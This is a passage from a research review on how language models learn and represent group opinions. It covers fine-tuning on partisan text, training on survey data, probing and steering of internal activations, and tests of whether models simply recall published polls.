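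The test was lenient, because a model only had to identify which party liked someone more, not by how much. The fine-tuned model's score also depended on the prompt's wording and fell to 84.7% when the prompt contained only the name. With the highest-scoring wording, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in the training tweets. The models were therefore mostly repeating what members had written, and a program that searched the tweets got only one fewer item right.

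GPT-3 Curie got 28 of the 30 items right without any fine-tuning on partisan tweets. The two it got wrong, Anthony Fauci and Asian people, were among the five items on which the two parties' ratings were closest. The model had evidently learned most of what this test measures from its ordinary training text, but the result does not show which text it learned this from.

### News that people read

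A group's opinions can also show up in text that its members read but did not write. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) started with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words and had been trained only on Wikipedia and books. They further trained copies of it on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. They compared each copy with people who had named that outlet as their main news source in Pew surveys from March to June 2020.

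The researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses was "[blank]" to address the outbreak. They measured how much training on the news had raised or lowered the probability of "necessary" and its synonyms. Across all the questions and audiences, these scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of people giving each answer, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news training. The two figures' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Because the correlation pools questions, part of it may reflect which answers were popular with every audience rather than differences between audiences.

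The method did much worse on 22 questions about the economy, with a correlation of only 0.10. Among these, it worked best (0.38) on questions about how conditions in the country or local area had changed. The correlation was negative for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed, which makes sense because the news doesn't report whether a particular reader got a pay rise.

This study does not measure whether news changes people's minds. People who already thought the virus was a minor threat may have preferred Fox News. Training on an outlet's text can help a model predict its audience's opinions in either case, because the text and the opinions only have to be correlated.

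In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compared news with social media as training text. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on six similarly sized sets of text. Three sets were left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and the other three came from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. The models then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that scores people from −10 to 10 on a social and an economic scale.

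Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text moved them to the right. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa on the social scale from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.61 on the economic one, while news moved it by 0.64 and 0.90. Text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 usually left the models further from the centre than earlier text did, which is consistent with the models picking up growing polarisation.

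Feng and colleagues suspected that the shifts were small because the models had been trained on too little partisan text. But training RoBERTa on more of it, or for more passes, did not push the model to the extremes. The researchers also had no survey answers from the writers of the text, so they could not check whether the model's opinions matched theirs. The experiment shows only that partisan text can move a model's opinions toward those of the people who wrote it.

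### Subreddits that stand for demographic groups

On some subreddits, anyone may ask a question but only members of a certain group are supposed to answer. *OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) used 13 of these subreddits, including r/AskAGerman and r/AskWomen, to train 11 versions of Meta's Llama 2. Each version had its own adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original model unchanged. Each adapter learned from 11,000 to 20,000 pairs of a question and a highly voted answer.

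The versions gave noticeably different answers. On stricter gun laws, the conservative version's answer called for more guns, while the answer from the version trained on r/AskWomen strongly favoured stricter laws. But Haller and colleagues judged the versions mostly by reading their answers, which leaves room for error. They recorded the German version as supporting stricter laws, although its full answer ended "so why change the laws now?" They also did not compare the versions with a Llama 2 that had the subreddit's name in its prompt but no training on subreddit text, so it is unclear how much the training added.

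In a test with prompts from Wikipedia, 26% of the liberal version's continuations about liberalism were negative, compared with 16% of the conservative version's. The liberal version was also the most negative about four of the five racial and gender groups in the test. It may have learned a debating forum's critical tone as well as its opinions.

For the comparison mentioned earlier, Williams and colleagues used a later OpinionGPT, built on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. They had each version of the model answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times each. Training on Reddit made the share giving each answer more accurate for all ten groups, and for eight of them it worked better than telling Phi-3 which group to answer for.

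The versions may have improved because they learned what each group thinks, or because their answers became more varied, which would bring them closer to any group of people. The original model's answers varied less than real ones, and those of the Reddit-trained versions often varied more. Williams and colleagues compared each version's answer shares only with its own group's, so their comparison cannot separate the two causes. It would help to know whether the German version matched Germans better than it matched Americans.

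Their test of the links between questions gives some indication. Because it used the groups' average answers, a set of model versions that reproduced the differences between groups would do well even if every version were off by the same amount. A score of 0 means the pattern of correlations doesn't resemble the real one at all, and two halves of the real sample scored 0.999 when compared with each other.

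| | Individual questions | Twelve broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Told which group to answer for | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Since training on Reddit scored so low here, much of its success in matching the answer shares may come from making the model more like people in general. Or the separately trained versions may have come to differ in ways unrelated to their groups, whereas a single model given different instructions uses the same knowledge each time. With only ten groups, small errors in a few averages can also change many of the correlations.

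### Is the name of a community enough?

If pretraining has already taught a model what a community thinks, naming the community should work about as well as training on its text. *Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five political subreddits, such as r/Liberal and r/Conservative, and three about diet, such as r/keto. GPT-4o read batches of comments and wrote questions on which the communities would differ, along with each community's answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 on some of these questions and answers, then tested them on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had written in the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on topics that did not appear in the fine-tuning.

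| | 300 comments in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Subreddit named | Both fine-tuned and named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, politics | 20.2 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1, diet | 27.3 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5, politics | 50.1 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| GPT-3.5, diet | 58.6 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 62.6 |

Naming the subreddit worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, and slightly better for GPT-3.5 on politics. Llama scored low with 300 comments in the prompt partly because many of its replies didn't follow the instructions and had nothing to do with the question.

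The similar scores suggest that the models had already learned a good deal about these communities. But He and colleagues report no scores for the original models without a community's name or comments, and some questions have the same correct answer for several communities. Part of the 55% to 64% could come from choosing answers that would be plausible for any community. GPT-4o also wrote the training text and the answer key, so a fine-tuned model could score well by learning GPT-4o's portrayal of a conservative.

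Communities without names allow a cleaner test, because a model can't rely on a reputation it has already learned. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, identified such communities among 557,000 Twitter users who discussed dieting and body image by grouping people who retweeted one another. For each of six communities, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 of its tweets, using prompts as simple as "What would you tweet?" The tweets these copies generated were closer in emotion and toxicity to the community's real tweets than were tweets from an unmodified Llama 3 given 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt.

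The researchers then gave the copies a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The copy trained on a community that promotes anorexia had the highest risk score, and the copy trained on critics of diet culture the lowest. Training on tweets therefore affected answers to a questionnaire, a different kind of text. The order is what one would expect, but no members of the communities filled in the questionnaire, so the copies' scores can't be compared with real ones.

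*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tests how much the name of a community helps recent models that have had no such training. Wen, Lim and Ma collected highly voted comments on 2,194 posts about coronavirus news in 207 subreddits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote one comment on each post, with or without being told the subreddit's name. Knowing the name made the models better at ranking communities by how positive or negative they generally were, but it helped much less with individual posts. The share of comments with the right attitude rose from 59% to 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell from 63% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

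Wen and colleagues conclude that the models capture a community's general profile but not how it reacts to events. Their measure leaves little room for improvement, however, because even the most popular real comment had the right attitude on only 68% of posts, while randomly chosen tones scored 40%. On another measure, the correlation between real and simulated attitudes across posts, the name helped the newer model considerably, raising its score from 0.13 to 0.34, though the most popular real comment scored 0.57.

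The name also improved the newer model's match with the tone of comments in 95 subreddits and worsened it in 75. Many of these gains and losses may be chance, because each subreddit had only about ten posts and a single comment could change its score by ten percentage points. The mixed results might also mean that the model learned much more about some communities than others.

A model can also make a community too recognisable. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of a small IBM model on Reddit replies, naming the writer's community in the prompt. It defined communities in five ways, including by subreddit, by who replied to whom and by similarity of writing. Treating each subreddit as a community made it easiest for a simple program to tell which community the model was imitating, but it also produced the replies least like real ones overall. Grouping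 people by similar writing gave the opposite result on both measures. The study measured style and subject matter, not opinions, but a simulation that exaggerates what is typical of a group could show the same trade-off.

### Training on survey answers instead

A more direct way to teach a model what groups think is to train it on their survey answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. Each training example consisted of a group, a question and the share of the group that chose each answer. Training brought each model's probabilities for the answers closer to those shares, with the largest penalties for giving a low probability to a common answer.

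The researchers tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the models' predictions and the real answers, where a lower distance means a closer match.

| | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
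| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on survey answers | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on survey answers | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Survey training reduced the error of the four models by 32% to 40% on the Pew questions and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey, compared with the best prompt for each. (Suh and colleagues give a maximum of 46% for the Pew questions, but their results table does not support this.) The gains carried over to another organisation's survey, although both surveys cover the same country, and to groups that were not in the training data. For example, the training data had no answers broken down by age, but the error for age groups fell by about as much as for the groups it did include.

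To check whether the model was responding to the group in its prompt, Suh and colleagues prompted it with one level of education and compared its answers with those of people at every level. If it was, its answers should match people at that level best and match others less well the further their level is from the one in the prompt. The original Llama 2 7B did not show this pattern, but it did after the survey training, even though that training covered only two of the six levels. The same check on the Reddit-trained versions would show whether they had learned about their own groups in particular.

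It is less clear whether the survey training taught the model new facts about groups or taught it to use what it had learned in pretraining. A quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement, which fits the second explanation, but the model could also have quickly learned how Americans in general answer Pew's questions. The education result could partly come from the model interpolating between the two levels it had seen.

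Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, a method that fine-tunes several models on text from different communities and has a chat model combine their output into an answer. Its error on the Pew questions was 0.285, much worse than giving every option an equal share. But it was better than a simple prompt at identifying a group's most common answer, with an error rate of 55.6% compared with 72.7%. Chat models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, so the chat model's final step, rather than the community text, may have caused the poor match with the group's actual shares.

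Survey answers have two advantages over community text as training material. They are labeled by group, and pollsters weight them to represent the population. But somebody has to run the surveys first, whereas community text is available even for groups that no pollster has reached. Nobody has adjusted that text to account for some members of a group writing more than others.

### What fine-tuning leaves open

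These experiments make learning easier than it is in pretraining. The Republican copy of GPT-2 was fine-tuned only on Republican tweets, so it did not have to infer which community had written them. According to the hidden-author theory, a model in pretraining must infer the community from the text while also learning that community's opinions. Fine-tuning on one community at a time tests only whether a model can learn the opinions.

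In most of these studies, fine-tuning also starts from a model already trained on a lot of text about the groups. A few thousand posts by conservatives might teach the model what conservatives think, or might only make it draw on what it had already learned about them. Training GPT-2 only on tweets avoids this problem, but that model is tiny by today's standards and was tested mostly on its judgments of well-known people and groups. A stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would pretrain the same model with and without a community's posts and compare how well each version simulates that community.

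The writers in these studies are not random samples of the groups they stand for either. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their "Americans" are Americans who post on one subreddit. Nobody checks who answers there, and when the model answered as a woman, one of its answers was specifically an Australian's. Williams and colleagues had to compare the version trained on r/AskWomen with female respondents to the World Values Survey, most of whom have probably never used Reddit, so some of the mismatch they found may be a real difference between the two sets of people. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on text from people who followed politicians from only one party, who are likely to be more partisan than the average Republican or Democrat in the ANES.

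Votes on Reddit distort the sample further. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters on a forum support a policy, 40 oppose it, and everyone votes for every answer they agree with and no others. Each supportive answer gets 60 votes and each opposing answer gets 40. If there are at least five supportive answers, the top five will all be supportive, and a model trained only on those five will get no examples of the view that 40 of the voters hold. Real voters also reward jokes and early replies, so the effect is rarely this strong. But both OpinionGPT and the comparison with Gemini used the most popular responses, which can make a community look more united than it is.

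## Do models hold group information inside, and do their answers use it?

The fine-tuning experiments compare what goes into a model with what comes out. With open models, which anyone can download, researchers can also inspect the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. They can check whether those numbers contain information about a group and whether the model's answer depends on that information. A simulated respondent's bad answers don't prove that the model has no information about the group, because it might have information that doesn't affect its answers.

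### Probes and patches

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations.

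A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a piece of information. In the Bank of England working paper *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) used a linear regression as a probe to estimate figures such as a county's unemployment rate from language models' activations. Its estimates were more accurate than the figures the models wrote when asked, and a few dozen known examples were often enough to fit it. The models therefore had information about the counties that their written answers did not fully convey.

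Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on information held inside the model. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on the same sentence about Germany, copies the activations from one place in the network, and pastes them into the same place in the run about France. If the model now answers "Berlin", its answer depends on the information about the country in those activations.

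A probe can find group information in a model's activations even when patching that information has no effect on the answer, because later parts of the network may not use it. Suppose the activations are two numbers, a and b, and b is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. If the score for answering "yes" is 3a + 0b, a probe can predict the party perfectly from b, but changing b never changes the answer.

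A patch can also miss information that the model uses if copies of it exist elsewhere in the network. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a similar problem with credit decisions. Changing a model's activations along a direction linked to race affected its decisions, but a search for individual features that represent race found none, probably because the information was spread over many features.

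### Politicians on a line from left to right

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for political ideology inside three 7-billion-parameter chat models. For each of 552 American politicians, they wrote a prompt that named the politician, but not the party, and asked for a statement. They then trained a separate probe on each attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. This score is based on voting records and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

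The researchers tested the probes on politicians left out of the probes' training data. In each model, the ranking from the best head had a correlation of about 0.85 with the ranking based on the politicians' votes. Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, so the result was not just due to having many numbers to fit. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better than linear ones.

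Much of that correlation could come from party alone. If the parties were equal in size and every Democrat voted to the left of every Republican, a probe that identified each politician's party but ranked the members of each party at random would reach 0.75. A score of 0.85 suggests the activations also contain some information about how moderate or extreme each politician is, but less than the score might seem to imply.

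The voting scores are public, so the models could have memorised them. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without further training, to prompts that named 400 American news outlets. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant. Memorised scores would not help with that task, though the models may have read which outlets people call liberal or conservative.

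The researchers also steered the models by changing their activations as they wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. They did this by adding more or less of the direction the probes had found. Steering further to the right generally produced more conservative essays. The correlation between steering strength and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. GPT-4o rated the slant, and its ratings closely matched those of ten human annotators on a sample.

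*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used the text of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, rather than the politicians' names, to study Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.945, which means the probe scores a randomly chosen Republican's tweet above a randomly chosen Democrat's 94.5% of the time.

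Comparing a pair of tweets is easier than classifying a single one, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores followed a bell curve, a simple cutoff would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly. That is still much better than the model's own answers, but the probe learned from many labelled tweets, while the model had no examples. The probe may also have learned the habits of individual politicians, since many tweet often and Tam reports no test on politicians new to the probe.

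Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction at layer 18 of 32. For a prompt about raising the minimum wage to $15, the model described a study by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute showing benefits for workers when pushed left, and a study by the libertarian Cato Institute showing costs for families when pushed right. But the model opposed repealing Obamacare whether Tam pushed it left or right, and it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" after Tam removed the direction. The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians. Tam gives examples from 150 prompts but no overall success rate.

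Tam's results suggest that a single line from left to right is too simple. The direction between the average Republican and average Democratic tweets had an AUC of only 0.715, much lower than the trained probe's. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) instead looks for separate directions for different dimensions of political opinion.

Steering experiments show that a model's output can change when researchers push its activations far enough along a direction. Tam used pushes 15% to 30% as large as the model's activations at that layer. An ordinary backstory may change the activations much less, so these experiments do not show how much a simulated respondent's answers depend on the same information.

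### Information about people the prompt does not label

Models also store information about characteristics that a prompt only hints at. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found directions for demographic characteristics in four open models, and these directions responded to cues such as a user's name and occupation. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found similar directions in several open chatbots and called them a "User Model".

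This fits the hidden-author theory, but *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that explicit labels and indirect cues for race and ethnicity activate some internal features unevenly. That could help explain why Tonneau and colleagues got different answers from models when they used names, labels or dialect to indicate the same group.

Political instructions can also change how a model represents ordinary words. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) told models to take a liberal or conservative point of view and examined their representations of 10,000 common English words. Representations consistent with the assigned point of view appeared in the second half of the network.

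### Can a probe estimate opinions better than the model's answers?

Knowing that someone is a Republican is different from knowing what share of Republicans support a policy. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict the share of a group choosing each answer, across 22 demographic groups and many topics. The probes' predictions matched the real shares 52% to 66% better than the models' own next-token probabilities. The improvement was close to that from fine-tuning and took nearly 300 times less computation.

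The information appeared rapidly in the middle layers. Jahanparast and colleagues identify the unembedding, the model's last step, as the source of the gap between the activations and the answers. According to Paper Notes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a summary of the study, training only the unembedding produced 75% to 78% of the gains from fuller fine-tuning. Much of the useful information was therefore probably in the model beforehand, and training on survey answers may mostly help a model express what it has already learned about groups rather than teach it new facts.

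However, a probe trained on real survey answers can also learn how Americans in general respond to surveys, for example that they seldom all choose the same option. That would improve its predictions for all 22 groups even if it could not tell the groups apart.

Jahanparast and colleagues also found features in the attention heads that responded selectively to particular groups, and changing these features moved the model's answers toward or away from those of some groups. Paper Notes gives a score of 0.94 for steering from people without a high school diploma to college graduates, where 1 would mean that the steered answers matched the model's own answers for college graduates. A high score therefore shows that the features control the difference between the model's answers for the two groups, but not that this difference is large or correct.

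### Comparing distances between 169 groups

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether groups with similar opinions are also represented close together inside a model. The study used 169 groups, each defined by two characteristics, such as Asian Hindus (race and religion) or Democrats aged 18 to 29 (party and age). The groups covered six such pairs of characteristics.

Robbani used answers from 15 Pew surveys to measure how much the groups really differ. For every two groups defined by the same pair of characteristics, the study calculated the average Wasserstein distance between their answers on up to 300 questions. This gave a matrix of real opinion distances.

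The study then built a matching table of distances inside Mistral-7B, a small open base model. For each group, Robbani wrote four prompts that stated the group's two characteristics and asked nothing about its opinions. The study recorded the model's activations at 1,089 places: 1,024 attention heads, 33 points in the residual stream and 32 other components. At each place, it calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of groups.

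Finally, Robbani calculated the rank correlation between the two tables at each place. An invented example with three groups shows how this works.

| Pair of groups | Distance between real answers | Distance inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats and old Democrats | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Old Democrats and old Republicans | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Young Democrats and old Republicans | 0.24 | 0.06 |

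Both columns put the pairs in the same order, so the correlation is 1, even though the distances themselves differ.

With 1,024 heads to choose from, some will match the real distances by luck. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head could still reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46. To correct for this, Robbani chose the best head using half of the groups and scored it on the other half, or chose it using three of the prompts and scored it on the fourth. The highest correlation after correction was 0.63.

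Prompts for similar groups also contain similar words, so two groups of Democrats may be close together inside the model only because both prompts contain "Democrat". Robbani measured the similarity of the wording with a separate small language model and statistically removed the effect of that similarity. This test used a single head, number 16 in layer 11, for all six pairs of characteristics.

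| Characteristics | Best head, corrected for selection | Head 16 in layer 11, without the influence of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.37 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.23 |

For education and income, the head's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.35 when Robbani removed the influence of wording, probably because the labels for education and income levels have a natural order that even a simple measure of word similarity picks up. The result for race and religion was weak throughout. The 0.23 could be due to chance, and the correlation at the best head ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 depending on the prompt's wording.

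The three highest figures in the last column all involve party. A head that mainly separated Democrats from Republicans could do well on those three pairs, because people of the same party tend to have similar opinions whatever their age, religion or race. So the results do not show that the model represents equally well how opinions vary with each characteristic.

Robbani repeated this part of the study with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base model and two versions of it that other researchers had trained further to simulate people. The same five pairs of characteristics gave clear results, and race with religion again did not. Further training on 10 billion tokens about human behaviour hardly changed the internal distances.

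### Swapping one identity for another

If Mistral's answers depended on this information, replacing the group in the prompt should bring them closer to the new group's real answers. Robbani found that replacing both characteristics brought them only about 0.004 closer on the Wasserstein scale, which is under 2% of the model's total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but swapping one age group for the other in the prompt moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points.

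On a different set of questions, the effect averaged 3.2% of the error. It was 9.2% for race and ideology but only 1.0% for education and income, even though the internal distances for those two were among the most accurate.

Patching gave a similar result. Robbani copied the activations of all 32 heads in a layer from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, at the point where the prompt gives the person's identity. For race and ideology, patching layer 11 moved the answers towards the real answers of the group the activations came from. This shift was 42% of the small shift produced by swapping the whole identity. No other pair of characteristics had a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For education and income, no single layer had a clear effect.

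Copying only head 16 never reliably improved the answers. For race and religion, it did worse than copying a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs of groups tested. So even when a head's internal distances resemble real ones, intervening on it may not improve the answers.

This may be partly because the internal distances change when the prompt includes an opinion question. For education and income, the correlation with the real distances fell from 0.67 to 0.10, and for age and party it fell from 0.67 to 0.39. It rose only for race and religion. But even with the question included, the characteristics with the more accurate distances did not have the larger patching effects.

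The patching tests used only 12 pairs of groups for each pair of characteristics, which makes small effects hard to detect. They also changed one layer at a time, except for one test that changed two, so they could have missed information stored across several layers. But that limitation would not explain why swapping the identity in the prompt, which changes every layer, had so little effect.

### A better average but not a better order

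Robbani also trained probes to predict each group's real answers from the model's activations, and tested them only on groups left out of training. Predictions from a probe that used only head 16 in layer 11 were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. This seems to confirm that the model holds more information about groups than its answers use.

But the probe was trained on other groups' real answers to the same questions, so it could predict well without using any information about the group in the prompt. Robbani compared it with a baseline that ignored the group and gave the average answer of the other groups. For age and party, the error was 0.133 for the baseline, 0.211 for the probe and 0.300 for the model. Much of the probe's advantage over the model may therefore come from what it learned about the questions.

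The probe also did very badly at ranking the groups on a single question, such as by how strongly they support a policy. Its rankings had a correlation of −0.05 to 0.07 with the real ones. The model's own answers did slightly better, at 0.06 to 0.11, while a second survey of the same size would have reached 0.81 to 0.86. The internal distances between groups match the real ones when Robbani averages over hundreds of questions, but this is not enough to predict how the groups will rank on any one question.

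The effect of swapping identities was also small compared with the baseline's error. The baseline uses how Americans answer each question but no information about the particular group, so its error of 0.133 is roughly the most a model could gain by also using that information. The gain of 0.004 is about 3% of that.

Other models respond much more to a change of identity. GPT-3's probability of a vote for Trump depended heavily on the party in the backstory, and Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between groups. Mistral-7B is much smaller than GPT-3, and Robbani asked about many kinds of opinion, not just votes. The study also took answers from the probabilities of option letters, which can differ from what a model would write in its own words. The small effect of identity on Mistral's answers may therefore depend on the model, the questions or the method.

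### Where the internal information could have come from

These studies make it unlikely that models match groups' opinions only because of how they respond to question format, such as by preferring the first option in a list. Robbani's prompts for measuring internal distances contained no opinion question or answer options, yet the distances resembled real differences in opinion. Kim and colleagues' probes worked on news outlets as well as politicians, which the format of a questionnaire would not explain.

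It is much less clear which kind of text the models learned from. A model could learn that young and old Democrats have similar opinions from their own posts, from outsiders' descriptions, or from published polls, since Pew often reports its results by age and party. Robbani's measure cannot detect a model that exaggerates the differences between groups but keeps those differences in the right order, because doubling every distance inside the model would leave the rank correlation unchanged.

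*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models infer a user's demographic characteristics from stereotypical cues, which shows that at least some of the internal information follows stereotypes. Robbani compared the distances between groups inside a model only with the groups' real answers. A more direct test for stereotypes would also compare those distances with what outsiders believe about the groups, much as Garg and colleagues compared word embeddings with both beliefs and facts about occupations.

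The evidence also comes mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, whose developers do not let outsiders inspect the activations. Larger models may store the same information differently or make more use of it. Robbani used only American surveys. Kim and colleagues studied only American politicians and news outlets, and they warn that a single line from liberal to conservative may work less well in countries with less polarised politics.

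## Are models recalling polls or relying on party labels?

Two of the simpler explanations for the match are that models recall published polls and that they rely on one strong cue, usually party. Some of the apparent match might come from the format of the questions rather than from knowledge of groups.

### Often-asked questions and new ones

If models mainly recall polls, they should do well on questions that pollsters ask every week and badly on questions that nobody has asked before. Morris, Leff and Enns tested this in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), written for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. They took 1,000 people from census data and used statistical models to assign each a likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each possible answer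 for 16 questions. The table shows the average error for ten of the questions.

| Question | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party to vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Making high-skilled immigration easier | 4.1 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 |
| Pardons for the January 6 rioters | 5.4 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
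| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Considering a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| Having heard about the American strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The top and bottom of the table fit the recall explanation. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, while the strike in Venezuela happened after GPT-5.4's training. But the two most accurate questions are also the most closely tied to party. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in the answers to both, so a simple regression on those three variables would predict the answers about as well as any method could. The researchers also weighted the simulated sample to match the mix of parties and past votes in Verasight's own surveys, which accounts for much of the accuracy on these questions.

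Recall explains the middle of the table less well. Pollsters have asked about single-payer health care and deportation for years, yet the errors on both were larger than on the narrowly worded question about Iran.

An earlier Verasight test by Morris and Leff has a better example of a new question. It covered 52 questions that researchers had submitted, and the average error was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. One asked whether people would be interested in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. Few pollsters are likely to have asked that before, but the error was only 3.8 points, presumably because the backstories included each person's 2024 vote. The model did worst on questions where party does little to predict the answer, such as whether employers respect online degrees (33 points) and whether people had received inadequate medical care (30 points).

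### Polls taken after training

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested recall more directly. They asked 16 models, without internet access, to estimate the share of a population giving each answer. They then worked out how many randomly chosen people a pollster would have to interview to be equally accurate on average:

worth in respondents = V ÷ G

Here G is the model's average squared error and V is the average squared error of a poll of one person. If 60% of a population supports a policy, a random sample of 23 people typically misses that figure by about 10 points, a sample of 49 by 7 points, and a sample of 345 by less than 3.

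On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all of the models had been trained, they were worth between 7 and 49. If the models were relying on recall, they should have done worse on the new polls. However, the new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better anyway, so the table makes a fairer comparison for four of the models, using only American surveys. The first row shows how many respondents a guess that gives every answer an equal share would be worth, as a guide to how easy each set of questions is.

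| | General Social Survey | Older Pew questions | New American polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 7.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 38 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 40 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 79 | 54 |

The General Social Survey questions were somewhat easier, since even guessing equal shares scored 1.6 times as high on them as on the new polls. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.3 times as high, which gives no sign of recall. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6.4 times as high, so it probably remembered some of the published results, as Bang and colleagues also suspect. There were only 21 of these questions, so the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

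Publication alone does not make a survey easy for a model. The results of Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which survey African and Latin American countries, were also public before the models were trained, but even Claude Fable 5.2 was worth only 17 respondents on each.

A new poll can also repeat an old question. In a set of weekly American polls, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 75 respondents on questions that came up in more than one week, and as accurate as a sample of 28 on questions that came up once. Part of that difference could be recall of earlier results, which can predict new ones well. On the General Social Survey, the 2016 and 2018 answers predicted those from 2021 and 2022 as well as a sample of 75 respondents would. But repeated questions, such as presidential approval, also tend to be the most partisan, so party could explain the difference too. Even on questions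 that came up once, the model was much more accurate than a guess of equal shares for every answer, so recall of earlier answers to the same question cannot fully explain its accuracy.

### Differences between groups on new polls

Bang and colleagues also asked models to predict how 20 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, race, party and 2024 vote, answered the weekly polls. The best model's predictions were as accurate as polling 27 members of a group. Using the poll's national result for every group was as accurate as polling 15 members, and several models did worse than that. Ratto found much the same with older surveys.

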